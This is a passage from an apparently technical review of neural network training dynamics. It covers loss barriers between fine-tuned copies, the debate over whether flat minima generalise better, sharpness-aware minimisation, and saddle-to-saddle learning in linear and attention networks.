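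More pretraining did not always improve stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the checkpoint with the most pretraining led to the highest barriers. When they fine-tuned OLMo, a language model with about a billion weights, on school mathematics problems, it also tended to become less stable with more pretraining. The image transformer with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as one of the same size without it. Kwok and colleagues suspect that heavily pretrained models overfit their pretraining data and become fragile, but did not test this.

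These results make it hard to give a general rule for when a run is committed. A network that is no longer sensitive to the order of its pretraining data can become sensitive to data order again when the task changes.

### Similar test scores, different rules

A barrier between two copies matters more if it is related to how they behave. Juneja and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such a relation in text classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained language model. Models trained on the same task scored similarly on ordinary test examples but fell into clusters. Loss stayed low along the line between models in the same cluster, but there was a barrier between models in different clusters.

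The researchers then tested the models on sentences designed to reveal how the models reached their answers. One cluster behaved as if it mostly compared the words and ignored their order, so a model in it could treat "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" as equivalent. Another cluster relied more on syntax. The ordinary test set contained too few such sentences to distinguish the two rules, but the straight lines between the models in weight space did distinguish them.

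Kwok and colleagues confirmed part of this pattern. Disturbing BERT early in fine-tuning produced barriers, and higher barriers were associated with larger differences in internal activity on the two tasks where they compared it. They did not test which rules the copies used on unusual sentences, so their results support linking barriers to internal differences but not specifically to word order.

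In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana and colleagues (2023) claim more generally that two models use different mechanisms if no low-loss line connects them. They define a model's mechanisms by which changes to the input leave its predictions unaffected. For example, a new background would affect the predictions of a classifier that recognises birds by the sky behind them, but not those of one that recognises birds by their shape. Lubana and colleagues also found that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model dependent on a misleading cue, such as the background, even when relying on it no longer helps on the new data.

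The claim can hold only after allowing for reordered units, because the two networks that compute |x| behave identically yet have a barrier between them. In large networks, it is hard to check whether reordering would remove a barrier. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that finding the best match between weights is computationally intractable in general for networks with more than two layers, so a failed search doesn't show that no suitable ordering exists. Kwok and colleagues also note that networks with no barrier between them can still give different answers on individual examples. A barrier is therefore a reason to compare two models on unusual inputs, but the comparison is still needed when there is no barrier.

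### What is fixed early

Even when the copies reach the same linearly connected region, their weights differ. In the fine-tuned ResNet-50s with no barrier between them, one copy was changed at the start by 0.001% of the initial weight scale, and by the end of training their weights were about 39.4 apart. A change a thousand times as large left them about 40.4 apart. So the copies did not approach a common attracting point, although they may have reached the same wide region of good solutions.

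In the two CIFAR-10 networks, the region seems to be fixed early in the sense that reordering the same data under the same training rule no longer changes it. Frankle and colleagues did not change the data or the learning rate, and Kwok and colleagues found that larger disturbances could still move a network to another region halfway through training. The results also provide little evidence about when particular behaviours develop. A network can learn a great deal after its copies stop separating, and language models can gain different capabilities with different random seeds.

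The experiment also doesn't identify an early sign that the region is fixed. Frankle and colleagues had to train both copies to the end to find out whether it was already fixed at step 2,000, and no formula gives the step in advance. Once measured, however, stability did help explain when one pruning method works. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights, reset the others to their values at step k, and trained the smaller network again. With k = 0, a ResNet-20 cut to 16.8% of its weights was unstable and ended 3.2 points less accurate than the full network. At a tenth of the learning rate, a ResNet-20 cut to 8.6% was stable and as accurate as the full network trained at that rate. Resetting the weights to a step slightly after the start also made pruned networks stable and accurate at the usual learning rate.

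## The test of whether flat minima generalise better

Solutions with the same training loss can generalise differently, making different numbers of mistakes on new data. If some feature of the loss landscape around a solution predicted those mistakes, we could tell how well a network generalises from the kind of solution training reaches. The best-known candidate is flatness. The hypothesis is that a minimum where the loss rises slowly in all directions generalises better than one where it rises steeply. This holds within some groups of similar networks, but it fails or reverses in wider comparisons.

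### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. They preferred such regions because the models there take fewer bits to write down. Rounding the weights in a flat region barely changes the error, so each weight can be recorded less precisely. A weight that can be off by 0.1 takes six or seven fewer bits to record than one that can be off by only 0.001. By the principle of minimum description length, models that need fewer bits generalise better, because a short description has little room for the chance features of one training set.

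A second argument starts from the fact that training and test data are different samples, so their loss landscapes differ slightly. Suppose the test loss is the training loss moved sideways by 0.1. This shift adds 0.05 to the loss at a minimum with curvature 10, but adds 5 at a minimum with curvature 1,000.

This argument assumes that the sideways shift is equally large at both minima, and the description-length argument assumes that the weights vary over the same range at both. Either assumption can fail in a neural network.

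### Large batches and sharp minima

Large batches speed up training because many processors can share the work of each step, but networks trained this way often did worse on new data. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, proposed that this was because large-batch training ends in sharper minima. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They then let each weight *w* change by up to 0.001(|*w*| + 1) and searched for the highest loss. They defined sharpness as the rise in loss, as a percentage of one plus the original loss.

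| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
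| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Networks trained with either batch size fitted the training data almost perfectly, so the difference appeared only on new data. Around the large-batch solutions, the loss rose sharply in only about 5% of the dimensions and was relatively flat in most other directions.

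Keskar and colleagues attribute the difference to the noise of small batches, which they think pushes the weights out of the basins of attraction of sharp minima. This is plausible, since a minimum can attract gradient descent and still repel SGD. They also trained a network with small batches for 100 epochs, saved a copy after each epoch, and continued training every copy with large batches. Copies saved after only a few epochs still reached sharp solutions, with no gain in accuracy.

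Sharpness and accuracy are only loosely related, though. Large batches made the solution about 170 times sharper on MNIST and lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while on CIFAR-100 they made the shallow network's solution only nine times sharper but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Keskar and colleagues also tried to improve large-batch training with altered images and modified training objectives. These methods narrowed the accuracy gap, but the solutions remained relatively sharp.

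Larger batches also mean fewer weight updates per pass through the data. One pass over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes 196 steps with batches of 256 and 10 steps with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) proposes longer training as the remedy. A survey, *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), describes experiments in which adapting the number of updates closed the gap completely. It also reports that training on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images loses no accuracy if, after a warm-up, the learning rate is proportional to the batch size. Much of the gap therefore came from how people trained with large batches, and sharpness may have accompanied the gap without causing it.

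### One function with two values of sharpness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) makes the best-known theoretical objection by showing that the usual measures of flatness can change enormously while the network's function stays the same.

The loss ½(ab − 1)² shows that minima can differ in sharpness without differing in generalisation. On the curve of minima ab = 1, the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The sharpness is therefore 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Both networks multiply their input by 1, so they give the same answer on every test example. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling of incoming and outgoing weights.

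Dinh and colleagues worked through three ways of measuring flatness:

- **Curvature.** Rescaling can make the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian as large as we like at any minimum where the Hessian is not zero. The same is true of the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues.
- **The highest loss nearby.** Within a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1), the loss stays below 0.011. Within the same distance from (10, 0.1), it reaches 0.5, because b can fall to 0, where the network outputs 0 for every input.
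- **Volume.** The loss is below 0.005 wherever ab lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which is a strip along the curve. Between a = 1 and a = 10 the strip has an area of 0.46, and every further tenfold increase in a adds another 0.46. The total is infinite, so by this measure all the minima on the curve are equally flat.

The example also shows the flaw in the argument about shifted landscapes. Suppose the factor that fits the test data is 1.1 instead of 1. The nearest minimum of the test loss is then about 0.07 away from (1, 1) but only 0.01 away from the sharper minimum at (10, 0.1). The smaller shift offsets the greater sharpness, so the test loss is 0.005 at both points.

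Dinh and colleagues could not show that their objection applies to a version of the worst-case measure that searches only a random subspace. Keskar and colleagues had also used that version, with 100 random directions, and large batches still looked sharper. For the deep network on CIFAR-10, the sharpness was 25 with large batches and 0.95 with small ones.

Training may also never reach the sharp copies. Under gradient flow on this loss, a² − b² stays constant, so weights that start near zero and escape the saddle there end near (1, 1) or (−1, −1), far from (10, 0.1). Finite steps also favour the flatter part of the curve, since (10, 0.1) is stable only for learning rates up to about 0.02. So sharpness affects where training can end even when it has no effect on what the network computes. Dinh and colleagues prove that a solution doesn't have to be flat to generalise, but among the solutions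 that training finds, flatter ones could still generalise better.

### Measures that ignore rescaling

One answer to the objection is adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021. It changes each weight in proportion to its size. If a changes by a fraction p and b by a fraction q, a product of 1 becomes (1 + p)(1 + q), wherever on the curve the weights started. With changes of up to 10%, the highest loss is about 0.022 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

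*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that this works for any rescaling of individual weights that leaves the network's function unchanged, including the main rescalings in ResNets and vision transformers.

Adaptive sharpness needs a further correction for classifiers. Scaling up the outputs of a classifier that already fits its training data lowers both its loss and its adaptive sharpness without changing any of its answers. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore measured sharpness both with the ordinary outputs and with outputs divided by their standard deviation across the classes.

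### Comparisons across thousands of networks

Before these corrections became common, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first very large comparison, reported in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and tested 40 possible predictors of the generalisation gap, the difference between test error and training error. Their main set had 2,187 networks, covering every combination of seven choices with three settings each: batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser. They trained all of these networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same low loss.

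Each predictor's score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictor puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. A worst-case measure of sharpness that allows for the size of each weight scored 0.484, so it ordered about 74% of the pairs correctly. The number of weights scored −0.175. Sharpness measures did best overall, which is the strongest evidence that flat minima generalise better.

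The score varied a great deal depending on how the networks differed. It was 0.824 for networks that differed only in depth and 0.762 for those that differed only in learning rate, but 0.148 for those that differed only in dropout. An older version of the measure scored −0.359 on dropout, which means the sharper networks mostly had the smaller gaps.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, criticised averaging over such differences. They argued that a theory of generalisation should give reasonable predictions in every setting it covers, so its worst failures matter more than its average score. They tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs, using thousands of experiments on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. For every measure, they found some change to the set-up for which it predicted the wrong direction every time.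 Most measures did reliably predict the effect of a larger training set. *Position* (2025) argued that many generalisation measures are fragile, and its comparison includes several measures of flatness.

Small convolutional networks might also be a special case, so Andriushchenko and colleagues looked at transformers and larger datasets, using adaptive sharpness. Their results contradicted both the strong hypothesis that sharpness correlates closely with test error and the weak one that the flattest networks do well even if some sharp ones do too.

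The first group consisted of 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. Sharpness had almost no correlation with test error when outputs were rescaled. With ordinary outputs the correlation was negative, and the flattest networks tended to have the highest error.

The second group included 71 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. Other researchers had fine-tuned them on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness did not predict which models classified ordinary ImageNet photographs best. On sketches, artistic renderings and unusually difficult photographs, the sharper models consistently did better. The flatter models had mostly been fine-tuned at higher learning rates, which change more of the features that CLIP learned in pretraining. Those features came from a much larger dataset and worked better on unfamiliar kinds of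 images, so the flatter models had lost more of the original model's robustness.

### The learning rate behind the correlation

To find out why their results differed from earlier ones, Andriushchenko and colleagues went back to CIFAR-10. They trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers from random weights and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same kind of altered images, lower sharpness went with lower test error, as the hypothesis predicts. Across all the ResNets, however, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 in one case and −0.36 in another. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

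In both architectures, networks trained at a higher learning rate were flatter. This is expected for ordinary sharpness, because the edge of stability lies at 2/η, but it was also true of adaptive sharpness. Sharpness therefore appears to predict generalisation well when higher learning rates help and poorly when they hurt. Higher rates often help when a ResNet is trained from scratch, but they can make a fine-tuned model considerably worse on unfamiliar data.

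Sharpness is thus most useful for comparing convolutional networks that share an architecture, dataset and data augmentation method, and differ mainly in learning rate or batch size. Even then, it may add little to what we already know from the training settings.

Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example where the right definition of flatness depends on the data. Their network multiplies each input feature i by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ, and sums the results. Under a simplifying assumption about the data, an adaptive measure that averages over random changes equals the sum of the sizes of these products, while a worst-case measure equals the largest of them. A solution that uses one feature with a product of 1 is therefore flatter by the average measure than one that uses four features with products of ½ (1 against 2), but sharper by the worst-case measure (1 against ½). The average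 measure is the better guide if the true rule depends on only a few features, and the worst-case measure is better if it depends on many. In 200 such networks trained on a task with few relevant features, the average measure reached a correlation of about 0.8 with test loss.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

A more direct test is to make training favour flat regions and see whether test error falls. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, do this by lowering the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the weights instead of the loss at the weights themselves. Finding the exact maximum at every step would take too long, so they approximate it:

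1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill, by adding ρg/|g|.
3. Compute the gradient at this new point, on the same batch.
4. Go back to the original weights and subtract η times the second gradient.

Each step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) needs two gradients, so it takes about twice as much computation as a step of SGD. To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the SGD runs last up to twice as many epochs and used the best result from those runs. SAM still gave lower test errors in every CIFAR setting they report. With simple alterations to the images, SAM reduced the error of a Wide ResNet from 3.5% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.8% to 16.5% on CIFAR-100. It reduced the error of a larger network, PyramidNet, from 19.7% to 14.6% on CIFAR-100.

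SAM changes the dynamics of training as well as where it ends up. On a parabola with curvature 10, η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.05, gradient descent converges to the minimum, but SAM ends up alternating between about 0.017 and −0.017. SAM's uphill step stays the same length near the minimum, so the weight keeps overshooting.

In a curved valley, the jumps from side to side also move the weights along the floor. For example, with the loss ½(ab − 1)², η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, a SAM step from (2, 0.55) lowers a by 0.0122, while a step from (2, 0.45), on the other side of the valley, raises it by only 0.0081. Weights that keep crossing the valley therefore drift towards the flatter stretch near (1, 1). Gradient descent's oscillation at the edge of stability lowers sharpness in a similar way, but SAM also lowers it at learning rates where gradient descent would settle.

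These gains would support the flatness hypothesis if SAM improved generalisation only by finding flatter solutions. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a case where that cannot be the whole explanation. They gave small two-layer ReLU networks inputs made of 30 numbers, each 1 or −1, and trained them to output the product of the first two. They used 100 training examples and measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. Small changes to the architecture gave very different results:

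| Architecture | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM find one that generalises? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| With bias | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias, which is a constant that a unit adds to its weighted inputs, allows the network to memorise. Suppose one hidden unit has incoming weights equal to a training example and a bias of −29. On that example the weighted sum is 30, so the unit outputs 1. Any other input differs in at least one place, so the sum is at most 28 and the unit outputs 0. With one such unit for each training example, the network fits all 100 examples and outputs 0 for the other billion or so possible inputs. Wen and colleagues prove that a memorising solution of this kind can be as flat as any perfect solution. Another equally flat solution implements the correct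 rule, so we cannot use flatness to tell the two apart.

Without a bias, a unit cannot single out one example in this way. Given enough training examples, all the flattest solutions then approximate the rule. With simplified batch normalisation, the proof needs a stricter condition on the training set, but SAM found a good solution even when the condition did not hold. The weights from each of the two relevant inputs had a norm of about 42.5, compared with at most 5.65 for any other input.

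The most informative case is the network with simplified layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden signals separately for each input. Some of this network's flattest solutions fail on new data, yet SAM found one that generalised. Some other property of SAM must explain this, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it is. Their networks and task are artificial, so flatness may still contribute to SAM's gains in a Wide ResNet, but those gains alone do not prove that it does.

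### Attraction or sheer volume

Where training reliably ends in flat regions, there are two possible reasons. The update rule may drive the weights there, through the 2/η limit, the oscillations or the batch noise. Or flat regions may fill so much of weight space that almost any method of finding a low loss would end in one. In many dimensions, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. For example, a region twice as wide as another in 1,000 directions, and equally wide in the rest, has about 10³⁰¹ times the volume.

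We can separate the two explanations by finding networks without gradients. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) does this, and one of its methods draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly. On small training sets, the networks found without gradients did about as well on new data as those trained with SGD, so following the gradient was not necessary for generalisation there. But this method quickly becomes impractical as the training set grows. With two classes, if a random network has an even chance of classifying each example correctly, it takes about a million draws to fit 20 examples and about 10¹⁵ to fit 50.

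*Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* (Mingard et al., 2021) compares how often SGD reaches a particular function with an estimate of how often random weights that fit the training data would compute it. The two were strongly correlated. This method adds up all the rescaled copies of a network, since they compute the same function, instead of comparing their sharpness. Drawing the weights from a fixed distribution keeps the volumes finite. The local learning coefficient refines the idea of volume by measuring how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted loss is lowered.

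*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measures the volumes of minima directly. The claim in its title is compatible with the volume explanation if the sharp minima that generalise are so small that training seldom finds them.

Volume cannot be the whole explanation either, because the learning rate and SAM both change the test error on the same landscape. Volume may explain why networks that fit their training data generalise at all, and the update rule may explain the smaller differences between training methods. If so, networks could generalise even if training were not attracted to flat minima.

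### Equal scores and different rules

Test error is an average, and models with the same average can behave very differently. Andriushchenko and colleagues studied 50 BERT models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the classifier's starting weights and the order of the data. They scored very similarly on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% in one category of HANS, a test designed to expose shortcuts such as relying on shared words.

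Adaptive sharpness did not distinguish these models. Its correlation with test error was sometimes slightly negative and never exceeded 0.04, even in the category where the models differed most.

If one in a thousand ordinary test sentences belonged to that category, a model with 55% accuracy on it would score only 0.05 percentage points higher overall than a model with 5%. Sharpness has a similar limitation because it is a single number for how much the average loss changes when the weights change. Two models can be equally sharp even if one relies on word order and the other ignores it. Juneja and colleagues did distinguish such strategies by measuring loss barriers, but only by comparing pairs of models.

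## Linear networks that learn in predictable steps

We cannot tell from sharpness which rule a network has learned, but for deep linear networks we can calculate from the training data what the network will learn and when. These networks multiply their input by several weight matrices in turn, with no activation function in between. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the loss of a deep linear network depends on products of weights, so it still plateaus and drops suddenly during training. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived formulas for the whole course of training.

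### Splitting the data into modes

Take a linear network with two weight matrices and squared error as its loss. Suppose that the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, which a common preprocessing step called whitening ensures. The only feature of the data that then affects training is the correlation between each input and each output. For example:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
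| Output 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The singular value decomposition, a standard operation on matrices, splits this table into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs, and its singular value s measures the strength of the link. This table has three modes:

- With strength 4, the sum of inputs 1 and 2 drives the sum of outputs 1 and 2.
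- With strength 2, the difference between inputs 1 and 2 drives the difference between outputs 1 and 2.
- With strength 1, input 3 drives output 3.

In general, the modes compete for hidden units while the network learns them. Saxe and colleagues avoid this by choosing starting weights that give each mode its own direction in the hidden layer. The modes then never interact, so we can follow each one with two numbers.

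### The timing formula

Let p be the weight from a mode's input pattern to the hidden layer, and q the weight from there to its output pattern. Their product a = pq measures how much of the mode the network has learned. The mode adds ½(s − a)² to the loss, which is the earlier example with a curve of minima, but with a target of s instead of 1. Under gradient flow,

dp/dt = q(s − a)

dq/dt = p(s − a)

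If p and q start equal, they stay equal, so p² and q² are both a. The product rule gives

da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a) = 2a(s − a)

With a starting value of a₀, the solution is

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e⁻²ˢᵗ)

This is an S-shaped curve. At first a grows exponentially but is too small to affect the loss. Then it rises steeply, and it levels off as it approaches s. It reaches half of s at

t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1)

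Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, so at η = 0.001 a time of 1.04 is about 1,040 steps.

| Strength s | Half learned at, for a₀ = 0.001 | Half learned at, for a₀ = 0.000001 | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.04 | 1.90 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 3.45 | 6.91 | 2.20 |

The loss starts at about 10.5 and drops to about 2.5, then 0.5, then 0. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait before each drop but don't change how long the rise from 10% to 90% takes, so the steps in the loss curve become more distinct.

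Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items. Each item had 1,000 features generated by a random process on a branching tree, so items closer together on the tree shared more features. They tracked seven modes in a linear network with small random starting weights, which let the modes compete, and in a network with tanh activations. The formula was a reasonable approximation for both, though competition and the tanh function delayed learning. They warn that the agreement with the tanh network probably depends on the task.

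The order in which the network learns the modes also predicts temporary mistakes. Suppose only input 1 is switched on in the example above. Once the network has learned the mode of strength 4, it gives 2 for both outputs, because it still treats inputs 1 and 2 as the same. After it learns the mode of strength 2, the outputs change to the correct 3 and 1. Output 2 therefore rises too high and then falls, even though every mode only grows. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), Saxe and colleagues proposed deep linear networks as a theory of how people acquire concepts. According to the review *Neural networks* (2023), the theory qualitatively captures how children learn broad categories before narrow ones. It also captures semantic illusions, which are temporary false beliefs about familiar things.

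### Saddles along the path

When all the weights are zero, the gradient is zero and the network is at a saddle. At that point, the Hessian has eigenvalues s and −s for each mode. The difference between p and q shrinks while their sum grows like eˢᵗ, so the network learns the strongest mode first. When it has nearly learned that mode, the weights are close to another stationary point, where the mode is fully learned and the other two are still at zero. That point is also a saddle, because learning either remaining mode would lower the loss.

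In the example, a stationary point can have any combination of the three modes complete, which gives eight possibilities. The global minima have all three complete, and the other seven possibilities are saddles. A run from small starting weights passes close to three of these saddles in turn, first the one with no modes complete, then the one with the strongest mode complete, and then the one with the two strongest complete. This is consistent with the theorem on saddle avoidance, because the weights slow down near each saddle but do not converge to it.

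The loss thus plateaus while the weights slowly escape a saddle, and drops as they leave it. Throughout training, the same set of global minima attracts the weights from almost every starting point. When the loss drops, no attractor appears or disappears, and the weights do not move into a different basin of attraction, so a sudden change in a loss curve is not evidence of either.

The next drop in the loss also has a precursor. In the example with a₀ = 0.001, the strongest mode is half learned at t = 1.04, when the second has reached 3% of its final strength and the third 0.8%. The third mode's contribution to the loss has fallen only from 0.499 to 0.492, but its strength has grown almost eightfold. Anyone who knew the modes could measure this growth during the plateau and calculate when the plateau would end.

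More layers change the waiting times. With three weight matrices, the equation becomes

da/dt = 3a^(4/3)(s − a)

For a₀ = 0.001, the modes are then half learned at about 2.4, 4.7 and 9.1. For a₀ = 0.000001, the weakest mode takes about 99, compared with 6.9 in the network with two matrices. Because the Hessian at the origin is now zero, small weights no longer grow exponentially there. Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks with up to 100 layers on handwritten digits and found that learning time still levelled off as depth increased, as long as they kept the modes separate at the start and retuned the learning rate for each depth. With ordinary random starting weights, deeper networks took longer to learn.

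### Removing modes with weight decay

Weight decay can remove the modes one at a time. If we add the penalty β(p² + q²) to a mode's loss, the best value of a is s − 2β, or zero once β exceeds s/2. As we increase β, the modes in the example vanish at β = 0.5, 1 and 2, weakest first, the reverse of the order in which the network learns them.

In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) used the same kind of penalty to look for saddles in a nonlinear network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained it without a penalty, then raised β in small steps and trained it to convergence after each one. The error rose in jumps, and at each of the five large ones the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks that started from different minima gave indistinguishable curves. Near one of the jumps,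 an eigenvalue of the Hessian of the unpenalised error fell below zero, as it should if the weights were approaching a region where that error curves downwards.

These jumps happen as the penalty changes, with the network retrained each time. In the linear example, the order of removal mirrors the order of learning because the same s determines both. Ersoy and colleagues did not show this for their classifier. To find out whether an ordinary run at a fixed penalty passes the same saddles, someone would have to track the digits during that run.

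### Adding one unit at a time

A similar sequence of saddles exists in many nonlinear networks. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical under gradient flow, so the network behaves as if it had one fewer unit. In many architectures, a unit whose weights are all zero also keeps them at zero. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses these facts to show that every stationary point of a narrow network has counterparts in a wider one. These counterparts are usually saddles, because the extra unit could lower the loss.

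Near such a saddle, the wide network computes a function that a narrower network could also compute. Each drop in the loss then brings one or a few more effective units into use. This raises the rank of the overall matrix in a linear network and adds a kink to the function in a ReLU network. In a network with attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions, it adds an attention head.

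In a linear network, the units come into use one at a time because weights grow fastest in the direction of the strongest mode, which is determined by the data. But if the hidden signals are quadratic in the incoming weights, small differences between the starting weights are enough to make the units come into use one at a time. Zhang, Saxe and Latham illustrate this with the equation dv/dt = v². If one weight starts at 0.001 and another at 0.0009, the second is still only about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. Under dv/dt = v, the second would be at 0.9 when the first reached 1.

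They tested the distinction on linear networks and on linear attention, which leaves out the softmax function that normally turns attention scores into proportions. Linear attention belongs to the quadratic case. The theory correctly predicted how both would respond to two changes:

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More hidden units or attention heads | little effect | shorter plateaus |
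| Modes of equal strength | only the first plateau remains | plateaus shorten but remain |

This is stronger evidence than matching a finished loss curve, because two explanations that both produce steps could have led to different predictions here.

The theory also predicts when not to expect steps. Two-layer tanh networks with small weights are almost linear at first (tanh(0.1) is about 0.0997), so their weights first align with the strongest mode. As the weights grow, the network stops behaving like a narrower one, and no mechanism leads it to the next saddle. This fits the warning by Saxe and colleagues that their success with a tanh network might not carry over to other tasks. Linear attention that merges its key and query weights into one matrix need not learn in steps either, because a single head can express the full solution.

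Zhang, Saxe and Latham prove that the saddles exist in deep networks too, but their analysis of the path between saddles covers only two-layer networks and is partly heuristic. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) analyses the escape from the first saddle. In the best escape direction, the largest singular value of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as large as any other in that layer, so in layer 16 it is at least twice as large. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) finds that, in a small transformer-like model, the first stage takes time proportional to log(1/ε), where ε is the scale of the starting weights. During that stage, the attention weights stay close to zero while other weights align in a single direction.

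For training with random batches, *SGD Learning on Neural Networks* proves that certain two-layer networks, under technical assumptions about how SGD runs, find the relevant inputs in sequence by moving from saddle to saddle. The time this takes depends on the "leap", roughly the largest number of new inputs the network must discover at once. For d inputs, the paper conjectures a time of about d² for leaps of up to 2 and dˡ for a larger leap l. With 100 inputs, a leap of 3 would thus take about a hundred times as long as a leap of 2.

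### A race between dormant units

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn this picture into a procedure for predicting the order, timing and size of the drops in two-layer networks. They divide the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones. The procedure then repeats two stages:

1. Each dormant unit turns towards the direction in which its output best matches the error left by the active units. The better the match, the faster its weights grow. The first unit whose weights reach a norm of 1 becomes active.
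2. All the active units adjust together until the loss stops falling. This changes the remaining error, and the race begins again.

For diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own pair of weights, Kunin and colleagues prove that the procedure matches gradient flow as the starting weights approach zero. For fully connected linear networks, they have a conjecture that agrees well with simulations, but no general proof.

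In one of their nonlinear examples, a network with 18 hidden units that square their inputs learns to add numbers modulo 20, as on a clock with 20 hours. It receives each number as a shifted copy of one pattern made up of three waves with Fourier coefficients of 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory predicts that the network will learn the largest wave first and that the loss will fall by 5, then 1.25, then 0.31. In the simulation, the waves appeared in the predicted order, and the procedure followed their growth closely. Kunin and colleagues trained on all 400 pairs of numbers, so the experiment does not address grokking, in which a network generalises long after it has fitted its training data.

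The procedure also works for a simple form of in-context learning, which means solving a new task from examples in the input without changing the weights. Each sequence contains pairs of x and y that follow a new linear rule, then a final x whose y the network must predict. Kunin and colleagues recover the result of Zhang, Singh, Latham and Saxe that linear attention learns this task one principal component at a time, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. If the variances are 4, 2 and 1 and each sequence has 31 pairs, their formula predicts that the loss will fall from 3.5 to 1.66, then 0.79, then 0.39. The loss does not reach zero because a single layer of linear attention cannot solve the regression exactly.

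In both examples, the data alone determine the loss levels but not the times. The formulas give only a lower limit on the waiting time, because they assume that dormant units align with the best direction instantly. This limit also depends on the size of the largest dormant unit. Kunin and colleagues have to run their procedure from the actual starting weights to get a more precise time.

### What the predictions depend on

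The timing formula predicts separate steps only when the starting weights are small. If a₀ is 0.5, the modes of strength 4 and 2 are half learned at times 0.24 and 0.27, and the mode of strength 1 is already half learned when training begins. The plateaus and the useful ordering disappear. Large starting weights can still lead to steps, however. Zhang, Saxe and Latham started linear networks with large weights of low rank, which made the networks behave like narrow ones. The loss fell quickly at first and only later reached plateaus.

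The two layers must also start in balance. Gradient flow keeps p² − q² constant, and if the absolute value c of this difference is large, a approaches s at a rate of about c, whatever the value of s. All the modes are then learned at about the same speed, without a plateau.

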